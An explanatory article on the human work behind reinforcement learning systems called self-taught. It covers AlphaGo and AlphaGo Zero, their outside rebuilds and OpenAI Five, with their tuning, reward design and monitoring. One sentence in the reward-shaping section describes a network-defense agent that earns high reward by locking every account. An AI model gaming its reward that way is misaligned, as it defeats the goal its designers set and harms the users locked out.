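# Human labor behind reinforcement learning systems described as autonomous

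## What reinforcement learning automates and what people still do

Reinforcement learning (RL) is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns a task by trial and error. The program acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts itself to make rewarded behavior more likely. Researchers have used RL to build programs that beat champions at Go and other games, and people often describe these programs as self-taught. In the preface to *Learning to Play*, a textbook on RL in games, Plaat (2020) writes that computers "teach themselves to play Chess and Go". The introduction credits many of the field's eye-catching successes to "experimental and engineering advances". Both statements are true, because computers do the learning once training starts, while people do the experiments and engineering that make the training work.

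### A program that learns noughts and crosses

For a program that learns noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe), for example, a programmer first writes the environment, the simulated task in which the program acts. This code stores the three-by-three board, permits only legal moves and works out who has won. The learning program keeps a table with one number for each position it can reach, a few thousand in all. Each number is an estimate of how the game will end from that position, and starts at zero.

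The policy is the rule that turns a position into a move. Here the program looks up the numbers for all the positions it could move to and picks the highest, except that one move in ten is random, so that it also tries moves it currently rates badly. The reward is +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. The opponent is a copy of the same program, which makes this self-play. After each game the program updates the number for every position it passed through:

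new number = old number + 0.1 × (reward − old number)

A position's value that starts at 0 rises to 0.1 after one win and 0.19 after a second, then falls to 0.071 after a loss. After tens of thousands of games, good positions have higher values than bad ones and the program rarely loses, although nobody has shown it a game or told it that the center square is strong.

A run is one execution of this whole process, from the empty table until it stops. Before the run, the programmer sets the hyperparameters, which are values that learning does not change. Here they include the learning rate (the 0.1 in the update), the share of random moves and the number of games. The random seed is the number that starts the computer's random number generator. Two runs with the same hyperparameters but different seeds produce different games, and in harder tasks they can produce programs of very different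 strength.

*SoK* (McFadden, Foley and colleagues, 2026), a review of RL in cybersecurity, describes the general form. At each time step t, the learning program (the agent) observes a state, chooses an action according to its policy and receives a reward r<sub>t</sub>. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected value of the sum Σ γ<sup>t</sup> r<sub>t</sub>. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* (Castro, 2025) points out that the value of a policy depends on γ. Which policy counts as best therefore depends partly on a number that a person chose.

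Go has far too many positions to store in a table, so programs for such games use a neural network instead, which is a large formula with internal numbers called weights. Training changes these weights little by little.

### The training loop and the research loop

The training loop, a cycle of acting, scoring and updating, runs without human decisions. Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2023) distinguish it from other machine learning because the agent generates its own training data by interacting with another program, and the quality of that data depends on what the agent has learned so far.

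The training loop sits inside a research loop, in which people (or, lately, AI agents) decide what to build, change, restart or discard. Suppose the noughts-and-crosses program finishes its run and still loses whenever it moves second. Nothing in the training loop can decide how to fix this, so the programmer, who suspects that the program explored too little, raises the share of random moves to one in five, wipes the table and starts again.

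Both loops are visible in the paper on AlphaGo Zero, the Go program that the AI company DeepMind presented in 2017. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues report that the training algorithm ran "autonomously without human intervention". This is a strong claim about the training loop, because the loop even included a form of quality control. Each new version of the network played 400 games against the best version so far and replaced it if it won more than 55% of them. People had chosen both numbers, but the comparison didn't require anyone to look at the games.

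The AlphaGo Zero team took its training hyperparameters from practice in image recognition. It used an optimization program to set the parameters of the system's lookahead search, using a network from a preliminary run, then optimized them again for a later, larger run.

### What "without human knowledge" covers

The title of the AlphaGo Zero paper suggests a broader claim than its text supports. In the abstract, Silver and colleagues specify that they used no human data, human guidance, or domain knowledge beyond the rules of the game. Unlike AlphaGo Zero, earlier versions of AlphaGo learned first from the moves of human experts and used features of the board that people had designed by hand.

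The authors are also careful about what remained. They list the Go knowledge that the program does use:

- the rules, including which moves are legal
- a scoring system that still gives a definite result when a game stops before the borders of territory have settled
- the fact that the board is a 19-by-19 grid
- the fact that rotating or reflecting a position does not change its merits

"Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge" lists the knowledge its program uses, including an item only if someone would have to replace it before the program could learn a different game of the same type. This is a sensible test for knowledge of Go, but it necessarily leaves out engineering, since knowing how to build a deep network, schedule its learning rate or spread the work over many processors carries over to the next game unchanged. "Without human knowledge" therefore means without game records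 or strategy. It doesn't refer to how much work the engineers did, and the paper's statement of contributions credits seven people with designing and implementing the learning algorithm alone.

### Seven kinds of labor

AlphaGo Zero had a clean task with known rules. RL tends to need more people in other settings. Castro writes that most, if not all, successful real-world applications of RL have required a team of RL experts. Such teams do seven kinds of work.

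1. Building the task and environment. Somebody writes the simulator and decides what the agent can perceive and do. On Atari video games, a standard test for RL, agents usually choose a new action only every fourth frame. Two common software libraries end an episode by default when the player loses a life, and two others do not. Castro's experiments show that either choice can change the scores considerably.

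2. Choosing rewards and scripted rules. People often add intermediate rewards to guide learning towards the real goal, which is called reward shaping. A poor choice can teach the wrong thing: McFadden and colleagues give the example of a network-defense agent that earns a high reward by locking every account. Scripted rules are instructions that people write by hand to restrict or override the agent, such as a ban on a type of move.

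3. Supplying human data. These are records of people doing the task, which the program imitates before or during RL. Training that uses none and starts from random weights is tabula rasa.

4. Designing the algorithm and the network. This covers the update rule, the shape of the network and any search procedure that works alongside it.

5. Tuning, the search for hyperparameter values that work well. Adkins, Bowling and White (2024), in *A Method for Evaluating Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Reinforcement Learning*, count 16 hyperparameters that a user must choose for DQN, an influential Atari-playing algorithm from 2015, and 25 for Rainbow, one of its successors. Many published results, they write, rest on default values plus informal tuning by hand. Where a program does the searching, people still choose which settings to vary, over what range, and how many runs to pay for.

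6. Watching runs and intervening in them. People read the learning curves, repair crashes, alter a run midway and decide when to stop. In 28 of the 66 papers that McFadden and colleagues reviewed, the researchers did not show that learning had leveled off before they ended training.

7. Judging and selecting results. Somebody decides which runs, opponents and tests count. Gorsane, Mahjoub and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a Standardised Performance Evaluation Protocol for Cooperative MARL*, show how much can hang on this. They took published data on 14 scenarios from the video game StarCraft, in which one algorithm, QMIX, clearly beat another, VDN. When they kept only six of the scenarios, a normal number for a paper in that field, the difference in performance disappeared.

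The phrase "without human knowledge" rules out the third kind and parts of the first, second and fourth (board features, rules of thumb, specialized networks). It does not cover tuning, watching or selecting.

### Degrees of disclosure

Labor counts as hidden when it is absent from the public account of a result, meaning the announcement, the headlines and the short version people repeat, even if it is described elsewhere in print. In DeepMind's announcement, *AlphaGo Zero*, Silver and Hassabis (2017) write that the program "becomes its own teacher" and present it as a step towards superhuman performance with "no human input". They leave out the preliminary run and the search settings. Axios' *New AlphaGo AI learns without help from humans* (2017) explains that the program used no human feedback or past games, but the headline omits this qualification. The paper's Methods section describes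 the tuning, but few of the people who saw the headline will have read it.

Disclosure is a separate matter. Work is disclosed if the paper reporting the result, or its appendix, describes the work fully enough for an outsider to tell what people did. It is partly disclosed if the team mentioned it but left out something substantial, or described it only later. It is never reported if the team has published no account of it.

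All three occur with AlphaGo Zero. The team disclosed how it tuned the search, naming the method, the goal and the network it used. It partly disclosed how it chose the training hyperparameters, giving the values and where they came from but not whether it tried others. The paper does not report hours worked or abandoned versions. One would expect the same omission if there had been nothing to report, so calling labor unreported requires some independent reason to think it took place.

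### What papers usually report

Partial disclosure was normal in the years when the best-known game-playing systems appeared. Joelle Pineau, a computer scientist at McGill University and Facebook AI Research, surveyed 50 RL papers from 2018 that had appeared at three leading machine learning conferences. As Pineau (2018), in *Reproducible, Reusable, and Robust Reinforcement Learning*, reported, about 90% gave all the hyperparameters of the algorithm they proposed. About 60% did so for the older algorithms they compared it with, 55% linked to their code, and only 20% specified how the authors had chosen the hyperparameters. (The figures look rounded, since 55% of 50 is not a whole number.)

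The gap between 90% and 20% means that many papers gave their final settings without explaining how they were chosen. A reader could copy the settings without learning whether they had taken an afternoon or several months to find. Pineau also illustrated how reporting only the best three of ten runs can make an algorithm seem to beat a baseline that it does not beat on average.

These numbers are now dated. Pineau proposed a checklist on which authors report the range of hyperparameters they considered and how they selected among them, and the NeurIPS conference adopted a checklist in 2019. According to *Machine Learning Reproducibility* (Pineau and Sinha, 2019), the share of papers with a link to code rose from under 50% at NeurIPS 2018 to 75% a year later. That figure covers all of machine learning, and the linked code need not contain any trace of discarded attempts.

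Nobody appears to have repeated Pineau's count on a fresh sample of general RL papers. The nearest recent figures come from McFadden and colleagues, who reviewed 66 cybersecurity papers from 2018 to 2025. Of these, 21 reported their hyperparameters completely, 24 partly and 21 not at all, and 38 did not discuss multiple runs. That looks much worse than Pineau's 90%, but the comparison is weak because these are applied papers from a different field, and McFadden and colleagues also expected details of the network. They did not measure how often authors explain their choices. *Hyperparameters in Reinforcement Learning and How To Tune Them* (Eimer, Lindauer and Raileanu, 2023) says that many RL papers still do not state how they obtained their settings, but gives no number.

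Researchers find out which human choices mattered by running ablations, experiments that remove one component to see what it contributed. Even a complete list of settings does not provide this information. The survey in *Position* (2024), a critique of benchmarking in RL, found ablations in 73 of 144 non-theoretical RL papers at NeurIPS 2022.

### How much labor, and how often

The significance of human labor in a particular system depends partly on how much there was. Hours would be the natural unit, but teams rarely publish them, so estimates usually rely on the number of people credited, the number of runs, and the number of times someone changed a run in progress. These are rough measures. A long author list may include people who only gave advice, and one engineer may have started a thousand tuning runs with a single command.

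The other question is whether people had to do the work once or continually. A year of engineering that nobody needs to repeat and a few minutes of daily judgment can add up to similar amounts of labor. But if people leave the research loop, the finished engineering stays in place while the daily judgment stops.

Building a simulator for the rules of Go is close to one-off work, since every later run can use it. Watching a run is at the other extreme, because it lasts as long as the run does. Tuning is harder to place. Adkins and colleagues note that different environments need very different settings, which suggests that each new task requires a new search for them. In *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (2026), the choice of hyperparameters accounts for most of the variation in results. Even within one project on one game, AlphaGo Zero's search parameters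 needed a second round of optimization for a larger network. A program carried out both rounds, but people decided to run the second.

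## Go: AlphaGo, AlphaGo Zero and the teams that rebuilt them

DeepMind built three versions of AlphaGo before AlphaGo Zero. The first relied mostly on human knowledge of good moves, and later versions used less and less of it. Far less is public about the engineering behind these programs than about their use of human knowledge. The best evidence comes from a 2018 paper on tuning by DeepMind researchers, and from outside teams that rebuilt the programs from the published descriptions and had to fill the gaps themselves.

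### The first AlphaGo

A typical Go position offers about 250 legal moves and a game lasts about 150, so no computer can try every continuation. Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, described a program that narrows the search with two neural networks. The policy network gives each legal move a probability, and the value network estimates who will win. The team trained them in stages:

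1. The policy network learned to predict the moves in 160,000 games that strong players had played on an online Go server. This took three weeks on 50 GPUs, the graphics chips that most neural networks run on, and the best version guessed the human move 57% of the time.
2. A copy of this network then played against earlier versions of itself for a day and learned from its wins and losses. It ended up beating the original in more than 80% of games.
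3. The value network learned to predict the winner from 30 million positions, each from a different self-play game. The team generated this data after a first attempt with complete human games had failed, because the network memorized the results of the games.

Besides supplying game records, people designed 48 maps of the board as input, which showed, for example, how many stones a move would capture. They also wrote some of the patterns that guided rollouts, in which the program quickly plays a position out to the end to see who wins. The self-play network from stage 2 was the stronger player, but the complete program played better when it took its candidate moves from the imitation network. Silver and colleagues suspected that this was because people consider a more varied set of promising moves. The team therefore used the imitation network in the version that beat the European champion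 Fan Hui 5–0 in October 2015.

A larger version beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, 4–1 in March 2016. The team trained this version's value network on AlphaGo's own fast games and repeated the procedure several times. Modern Descartes' *From GnuGo to AlphaGo Zero* (2025), written by a programmer who replicated AlphaGo Zero, describes the original AlphaGo as a single cycle, carried out by hand, of a process that later became automatic. AlphaGo Zero made that cycle part of training, so researchers no longer had to run it themselves.

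### How AlphaGo Zero learns

AlphaGo Zero uses one network for both jobs. Its input is the current board position, the seven previous positions, and whose turn it is. It starts with random weights and repeats three steps.

1. Search. Before each move the program runs 1,600 simulations. Each one starts from the current position and follows the most attractive moves until it reaches a position it has not yet examined. The network evaluates that position, and the result updates the averages for all the moves on the way there.
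2. Play. The program chooses a move according to how often the simulations visited it, and continues until the game ends.
3. Retrain. The network's weights change so that its move probabilities come closer to the search's visit counts, and its prediction of the winner comes closer to the actual result.

The search usually finds better moves than the network's first guess. Training teaches the network to guess those moves straight away, so the next search starts from a better guess and finds better moves still. In symbols, training reduces

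(z − v)² − Σ π log p

where z is the result of the game (+1 or −1), v the predicted result, π the search's probability for each move and p the network's. A further small term keeps the weights from growing too large.

The attractiveness of a move in step 1 is Q + U. Q is the average result of the simulations that have tried the move, and U is a bonus for moves that the network likes but the search has neglected:

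U = c × P × √(total visits) / (1 + visits to this move)

P is the network's probability for the move, and c is a constant that people choose. Suppose that after 100 visits, move A has Q = 0.50, P = 0.4 and 60 visits, while move B has Q = 0.45, P = 0.3 and 10 visits. With c = 1.5, the totals are 0.60 for A and 0.86 for B, so the search visits B next. With c = 0.1, they are 0.51 and 0.48, so it visits A again. The constant therefore affects how widely the program explores in every search during the games it learns from.

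After three days of training and 4.9 million games, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee Sedol. AlphaGo Zero ran on four TPUs (Google's own AI chips), while its opponent used 48. A second training run, with a network twice as deep, lasted 40 days and 29 million games. The resulting program beat AlphaGo Master, the strongest earlier version, by 89 games to 11.

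Nautilus magazine wrote that AlphaGo Zero had achieved mastery "purely by teaching itself". This is a fair description of how it learned Go strategy. The team also trained a network with the same architecture on human games, and the self-taught program overtook it within 24 hours.

Researchers usually express such results in Elo, a rating scale on which the difference d between two players predicts how often the higher-rated one wins:

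win rate = 1 / (1 + 10<sup>−d/400</sup>)

On the Elo scale, a player rated 200 points higher is expected to win about 76% of games. AlphaGo Zero was rated 5,185 after 40 days of training, and AlphaGo Master was rated 4,858. That 327-point gap predicts about 87 wins in 100 games, and AlphaGo Zero won 89.

Some of the improvement came from people redesigning the network. In the AlphaGo Zero paper, Silver and colleagues compared old and new designs on the same set of self-play games. A newer type of network, borrowed from image recognition, added over 600 Elo, and merging the policy and value networks into one added about 600 more. Each change added about as much as the 595-point gap between the version that beat Fan Hui and the one that beat Lee Sedol.

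### What each version dropped

| Version | Human game records | Hand-designed features and rollouts | Rotations and reflections of the board | Best-known result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan | yes | yes | yes | beat Fan Hui 5–0 (2015) |
| AlphaGo Lee | yes | yes | yes | beat Lee Sedol 4–1 (2016) |
| AlphaGo Master | yes | yes | yes | beat top professionals 60–0 online (2017) |
| AlphaGo Zero | no | no | yes | beat AlphaGo Lee 100–0 (2017) |
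| AlphaZero | no | no | no | beat the three-day AlphaGo Zero 60–40 (2017) |

AlphaGo Master already used AlphaGo Zero's learning algorithm and type of network, so the last step to AlphaGo Zero was to remove the human games, features and rollouts.

AlphaZero, the last program in the table, also plays chess and shogi (Japanese chess). In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) stopped using board symmetry, which chess and shogi lack. They also dropped the matches that tested each new AlphaGo Zero network, and instead continually updated a single network. With 5,000 TPUs generating games, AlphaZero overtook AlphaGo Lee after eight hours.

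The team used the same search settings for Go, chess and shogi, except for the amount of random exploration, which it scaled to the typical number of legal moves. It did not repeat AlphaGo Zero's search tuning for chess or shogi, which is evidence that some tuning only has to be done once.

### Tuning AlphaGo

No formula gives AlphaGo's win rate for a given choice of search settings, so the team had to play games and count the wins. *Bayesian Optimization in AlphaGo* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2018) describes how they did it. The team concentrated on the settings used during play because it already had fairly reliable methods for training the networks but knew less about how to set up the search.

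The AlphaGo team began by varying one setting at a time. For each value they wanted to test, AlphaGo played 1,000 games against a fixed version of itself at five seconds a move. Each game took about 20 minutes, and a batch of 1,000 took about 6.7 hours on 400 GPUs. Testing five values for each of six settings would have taken 30 batches, or 8.3 days, and would have covered each setting only on its own. Trying all 15,625 combinations at the same speed would have taken almost 12 years.

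Instead they used Bayesian optimization, a method for finding good settings when each test takes a lot of time or computation. A statistical model uses the results so far to estimate the win rate for any combination of settings and the uncertainty of that estimate. The program then tests the combination with the largest expected improvement over the best result so far, which favors combinations with high estimated win rates or high uncertainty. AlphaGo plays 50 games with the new settings, the program updates the model with the result, and the cycle repeats up to a few hundred times. Fifty games give only a rough measurement, with a standard error of about 7 percentage points, but the model combines information from many similar settings.

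In two rounds of development before the Lee Sedol match, tuning raised AlphaGo's win rate against its untuned self from 50% to 63.2% and 64.4%. Turning the Elo formula around converts a win rate p into points:

d = 400 × log₁₀(p / (1 − p))

For 63.2%, p / (1 − p) is 0.632 / 0.368 = 1.717. Its logarithm is 0.235, which gives 94 points. The same calculation for 64.4% gives 103. The tuners passed their settings on to the people developing the next version, so the gains accumulated. Together they come to 197 points, which corresponds to a win rate of about 76%. This is probably too high, since ratings based on a program's games against other versions of itself tend to exaggerate gains, as Silver and colleagues note in the AlphaGo Zero paper.

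The largest gains came from tuning the fast games AlphaGo played against itself to produce training data, at around a quarter of a second per move. The best settings for this speed were very different from those for normal play, and the team had no experience to guide it. Tuning gained 300, 285, 145 and 129 Elo in four important versions of these fast players. A gain of 300 points corresponds to winning 85% of games against the untuned player. Chen and colleagues write that each new AlphaGo depended on the quality of the self-play data, so the tuning affected what the networks learned as well as how the finished program played.

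The paper's best-known figure, a win rate of 66.5%, deserves more caution. In the abstract, it is the effect of tuning AlphaGo before the Lee Sedol match, but in the results it is the outcome of one task, tuning a formula for dividing up thinking time, against an opponent that spent a fixed 30 seconds on every move. According to the 2016 paper, the version that played Fan Hui already spent most of its time in the middle of the game, so part of the 66.5% may have been in place before the tuning.

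### How people used the tuner's results

Early versions of AlphaGo judged a position by averaging the value network's estimate with the result of a rollout, using the same weights throughout the game. The team thought this was clearly wrong but had no good way to search for something better. Once it had an automatic tuner, it wrote a formula in which the mixing ratio r changes with the move number m. Leaving out a term that turned out to be useless, the formula was

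r(m) = σ(σ⁻¹(r₀) + a × m)

Here σ is an S-shaped function that keeps the ratio between 0 and 1, r₀ is the ratio at the start of the game, and *a* controls how fast the ratio changes. The tuner had to find r₀ and *a*.

It had trouble doing so, and attempts to tune the formula by hand had already failed. When Chen and colleagues plotted the win rates, the good combinations lay along a narrow ridge, so changing either number alone made AlphaGo worse. They compared the formulas along the ridge and found that all of them gave about the same ratio, 0.48, at around move 150. For instance, a formula with a = 0.005 gives that ratio if r₀ is about 0.30, and one with a = 0.01 does if r₀ is about 0.17. AlphaGo's strength evidently depended on the ratio around move 150, which made sense to the team because its games against itself were usually decided between moves 150 and 200.

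So they rewrote the formula around that move:

r(m) = σ(σ⁻¹(r₁₅₀) + a × (m − 150))

This describes the same curves, but the tuner could now vary the slope without changing the ratio at move 150. The best version relied more on the value network early in the game and more on rollouts towards the end.

The tuner could only search within a formula that people had chosen. People also saw from a plot why the search was going poorly, and connected the pattern with something they knew about AlphaGo's games.

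As the networks improved, the tuner gave the value network more and more weight relative to rollouts. According to Chen and colleagues, this eventually led the team to abandon rollouts altogether. Rollouts are one of the human inputs that AlphaGo Zero is famous for doing without, and people decided to remove them after studying the results of several rounds of tuning.

The 2016 paper gave the values of five search settings, and Chen and colleagues explained the tuning in 2018. They say the team tuned AlphaGo "multiple times" but don't give the number of rounds or the hours people spent on them.

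### What the rebuilders had to supply

DeepMind published neither AlphaGo Zero's code nor its trained network. Several groups set out to rebuild the system:

- ELF OpenGo came from a team at Facebook AI Research.
- Minigo came from Google employees outside DeepMind. Jackson and Hoak, in *Minigo*, a set of slides about the project, give "We love Go!" as the first reason for starting it.
- Leela Zero is a volunteer project that used computers all over the internet, and Leela Chess Zero is its chess counterpart.
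- KataGo is the work of David Wu at the trading firm Jane Street.

"Details are missing in the paper," wrote Tian, who led the Facebook project, in the talk *Reproducing AlphaZero with ELF*. *ELF OpenGo* (Tian, Ma and colleagues, 2019) lists the gaps. The AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero papers both omit the exploration constant c and the virtual loss, a temporary penalty that stops parallel searches from all examining the same move. The AlphaZero paper also does not say how many recent games the network learns from at any time. The Facebook team settled on 1.5 for c, 1 for the virtual loss and 500,000 games, the last taken from AlphaGo Zero.

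ELF's experiments suggest that copying the 2016 paper's values, 5 for c and 3 for virtual loss, would have been a mistake. In shortened training runs, c = 1.5 clearly did better than 0.5 or 5. In matches with an already trained network, a virtual loss of 3 won only 36% of games against a virtual loss of 1, a deficit of about 100 Elo. The old values may well have suited the 2016 program, which had a different search.

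Hardware also caused problems for the Facebook team, which generated games on 2,000 GPUs that were slower than DeepMind's TPUs for this purpose. The team first copied AlphaGo Zero's procedure, in which all machines drop their games and start again whenever a new network wins its test match. It then switched to AlphaZero's continuous updating and produced games more than five times as fast.

### Runs that people changed midway

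ELF OpenGo's main run lasted about 16 days and 20 million games. The team stopped and restarted it twice, each time to make the learning rate ten times smaller. These changes were fairly routine, since AlphaGo Zero's training had used the same three learning rates on a fixed schedule. Tian and colleagues later judged that they could have reached similar strength with each stage half as long. They also chose the final model, from about 86% of the way through the run, by playing different versions against each other.

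The network that made ELF OpenGo famous came from an earlier and much less orderly training run. In spring 2018 this prototype won all 20 games it played against four of the world's top 30 professionals. The team had trained it with an experimental mixture of the AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero methods and had modified the code during training. Tian and colleagues write that nobody can reproduce the model for that reason, and they decline to describe it further. This labor is partly disclosed, because readers know that people intervened but not what they changed.

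The final model did not play those professionals. The evidence for its strength is that it was about 150 Elo better than the prototype, which did play them. Tian labels the final model "Reproduce our own progress!" on the timeline in his slides.

Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, reports that bugs slowed learning in the first 10–15% of Leela Zero's run. Later the project trained partly on games generated with ELF OpenGo's stronger networks, so its training was no longer pure self-play, though it still used no human games. The ELF OpenGo games probably made Leela Zero learn faster than it would have on its own.

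### Bugs and monitoring

A self-play system that contains a mistake often keeps running and learns something slightly wrong. Early in ELF OpenGo's training, the network overestimated White's chances. As Black, it therefore resigned games it could still have won, and these entered the training data as White wins, skewing the data toward White. To correct this, the team trained on equal numbers of Black and White wins. Batch normalization, a standard component that keeps the signals inside a network on a steady scale, was also using out-of-date averages, which made the network play worse than it should have.

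*Minigo* (2019) reports a ten-day training run on 800 TPUs that started from scratch and matched Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo in strength. Alongside the training loop, the system included monitoring and evaluation software, which the Minigo team found it needed to understand how the hyperparameters affected one another.

The programmer at Modern Descartes remembers being most surprised by how much effort went into monitoring and inspection tools. His team introduced and fixed "countless bugs" in the scoring of finished games, the tree search, the shuffling of data and the random noise that encourages exploration. None of this work counts as knowledge of Go. DeepMind's engineers may have had similar trouble, but the AlphaGo Zero paper describes only the system that worked.

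Leela Chess Zero spread this labor over a crowd. Tanksley and Wunsch (2019), in *Reproducibility via Crowdsourced Reverse Engineering*, describe how its developers built a first version from DeepMind's papers "with some assumptions". Volunteers suggested improvements on a public forum, helped to fix the code, and lent their computers to generate games. The program beat its first human grandmaster in April 2018 and won a major computer chess cup in February 2019. (Tanksley and Wunsch also claim that DeepMind did not provide the architecture of its network. That is wrong for AlphaGo Zero, whose paper describes the network layer by layer.)

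### Knowledge of Go that still saved computing time

KataGo showed that AlphaZero's method could be made much more efficient. Wu trained it on about 27 GPUs for 19 days, or 1.4 GPU-years, and it became stronger than ELF OpenGo, which had used about 74 GPU-years, roughly 50 times as much. KataGo started from random play and used no human games.

Wu then removed his improvements one at a time in ablation runs of about two days each and measured how much longer the program took to reach the same strength.

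| Component removed | Training time needed |
|---|---|
| Mixing many quick searches with a few thorough ones | 1.37 times |
| Forcing extra exploration, then hiding it from the network | 1.25 times |
| Letting the network take in the whole board at once | 1.60 times |
| Predicting the opponent's reply | 1.30 times |
| Predicting the final score and who owns each point | 1.65 times |
| Go-specific inputs and rules for ending games | 1.55 times |

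These factors multiply to about 9. Wu thinks this understates the effect because several of the techniques were still gaining value when the short runs ended. Wu also attributes some of the remaining difference to infrastructure.

The last two rows depend on knowledge of Go. Predicting who owns each point helps because a wrong prediction in one corner links the mistake to that corner, which a lost game alone can't do. Together the two rows account for a factor of about 2.6. AlphaGo Zero showed that a program can do without such knowledge, and KataGo's results suggest roughly how much more computing time that takes.

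KataGo's methods may not carry over to other games unchanged. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) treats KataGo as its closest model, but warns that Go and chess may need computing divided up differently. AlphaZero won at three games with shared settings, but those settings were not necessarily the most efficient for any of them.

### How much labor the papers left out

All of these rebuilds worked, and people were still attempting new ones in 2026, when a project called AutoGo used AI agents as the experimenters. An obvious objection to the claim of hidden labor is that outsiders succeeded with little more than the published papers. If so, the published method was sound and the missing labor was modest.

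The method in the AlphaGo Zero paper was sound, since ELF's prototype was beating professionals about six months after the paper appeared. Tanksley and Wunsch argue that rebuilding the system without the original code confirms the method better than rerunning that code would have. This seems right, because a rebuild cannot carry over an unnoticed trick from DeepMind's software.

The method also tolerates mistakes, and Tian called it "quite stable." A version that learned almost nothing about choosing moves still reached a decent amateur level, and one whose training data had a serious flaw still learned about a third of the time. AlphaGo Zero's three-day run therefore seems very unlikely to have secretly depended on people steering it.

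The number of successes is slightly weaker evidence than it seems, because the projects shared data and ideas. Leela Zero used ELF OpenGo's games, and KataGo adopted Leela Zero's practice of starting with a small network and enlarging it. There were probably also teams that gave up and published nothing.

"Modest" is about right for the labor of running the recipe. Rebuilders had to find a few constants, fix many bugs and build monitoring tools, and small teams did this within months or a couple of years. Most of this work had to be done only once, and later teams could skip much of it because several of the projects published their code.

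The rebuilds provide very little evidence of how much labor it took to find the method. The rebuilders knew from the start that self-play from random moves would work, that one network was better than two and that they could leave out rollouts. DeepMind's team had to discover these things. Chen and colleagues show that the team went through several versions of AlphaGo, each with its own round of tuning, before it was ready to make just one of these changes, dropping rollouts.

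## Dota 2: the ten-month training of OpenAI Five

OpenAI's work on the video game Dota 2 is better evidence than the AlphaGo Zero rebuilds of how hard it is to find a training method. The company trained a program called OpenAI Five from June 2018 to April 2019 and published a dated list of the changes it made during training. It then trained a second program, Rerun, from scratch, using what it had learned from the first. The difference between the two runs gives a rough idea of how much work went into finding the method.

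### The game and the results

Dota 2, made by Valve, is a game for two teams of five players. Each player controls a hero, a character with its own abilities, and a team wins by destroying the main building in the other team's base. Heroes grow stronger by collecting gold and experience. A game lasts about 45 minutes, and players see only the parts of the map near their own side's units and buildings.

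*Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes the system. OpenAI Five picks an action on every fourth frame, or about 20,000 times a game. Five copies of one neural network, which has about 159 million weights, control the five heroes. The network learned through Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that limits how far each update can change the policy. It played 80% of its training games against its latest version and the rest against older versions.

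On April 13, 2019, OpenAI Five beat OG, the reigning world champions, 2–0. The AI researcher Alex Irpan (2019) noted that one ranking put OG only 11th at the time, but he thought this mattered little because a program that plays at a semi-professional level usually needs only more training and small improvements to reach the top.

A few days later OpenAI let the public play against OpenAI Five, which won 7,215 of 7,257 games (99.4%). In 3,140 of those wins, the human side abandoned the game, often because it was losing. Excluding those games, OpenAI Five won 4,075 of 4,117 (99.0%).

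OpenAI restricted the game to 17 of Dota 2's 117 heroes and removed the items that let a player control several units at once. In an April 2019 post, OpenAI reported that it had spent several weeks training with up to 25 heroes, but that the system's play with the new heroes was not improving fast enough to reach professional level in time.

### What people supplied

When OpenAI (2018) announced OpenAI Five that June, it wrote that the system learned "entirely from self-play" and used "no human data". Two months later, OpenAI's *The International 2018* (2018) said that the system "teaches itself Dota from scratch". Greg Brockman, the company's chief technology officer, told Quartz that "as long as the AI can explore, it will learn, given enough time."

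The training games came from self-play, but people wrote the reward function, selected the program's inputs, and scripted several of its decisions. OpenAI disclosed much of this further down the page in its June announcement, so the labor was on the public record even though the short version of the story omitted it.

A win or loss after 20,000 decisions gives little indication of which decisions were good. Team members who knew Dota therefore wrote a list of intermediate rewards at the start of the project and later made only minor changes to it. Winning added 5 points, each unit of gold earned added 0.006, and losing one's hero subtracted 1. Killing an enemy hero subtracted 0.6 points, because the gold and experience from the kill already brought a large reward and the team wanted to reduce the total.

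People also decided how far heroes should share their rewards. If a hero earns ρ and the team's average is ρ̄, the hero receives

r = (1 − τ)ρ + τρ̄

where τ is a setting called team spirit. Suppose one hero earns 1 point and the other four earn nothing, so the average is 0.2. With τ = 0.3, the first hero receives 0.76 and each teammate 0.06. With τ = 1, all five receive 0.2. The team started with a low value, which makes it easier for each hero to learn from its own actions, and raised it during training.

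Berner and colleagues tested the value of the intermediate rewards by training a smaller system on wins and losses alone. They measured skill with TrueSkill, a rating scale similar to Elo on which random play scores 0 and a gap of about 8.3 points means an 80% win rate. The smaller system reached 155, well above the roughly 105 of a hand-written OpenAI program, but it learned much more slowly than the same system with the usual rewards. The version that beat OG scored 254, and the experiment was too small to tell whether a longer run without the intermediate rewards would have reached that score.

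Hand-written rules determined which items heroes bought, which they kept ready for use, the order in which they improved their abilities, and how the courier (a unit that delivers items) behaved. During training, the program randomly varied the list of purchases, drawing replacements from records of what people buy in real games. According to the paper, these records are the only data from human games that the system relies on.

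Some scripts remained for practical reasons. OpenAI team members explained one such case in an April 2019 Reddit thread, which one of them opened under the name nadipity. The program had learned to manage its inventory about as well as the script did, but training had become unstable in the weeks before the OG match, and the team suspected its recent additions. The team went back to an earlier saved version, which still used the script.

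Instead of the screen image, OpenAI Five received an observation of about 16,000 numbers at each step, such as the health of each visible unit and the time until certain monsters would reappear. Engineers chose these inputs and wrote the code that produced them. If they left something out, the program had trouble learning about it. For example, when the program failed to attack one hero's missile, the team took a long time to realize that "we were the blocker", as nadipity wrote.

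Finding such gaps was part of the daily work. Christy Dennison, one of the engineers, described watching replays for signs of a problem in training and asking whether the program needed a new observation. The people who rebuilt AlphaGo Zero also found this kind of monitoring necessary. It still missed a bug in the version that first beat amateur teams, which gave heroes a large penalty for reaching level 25.

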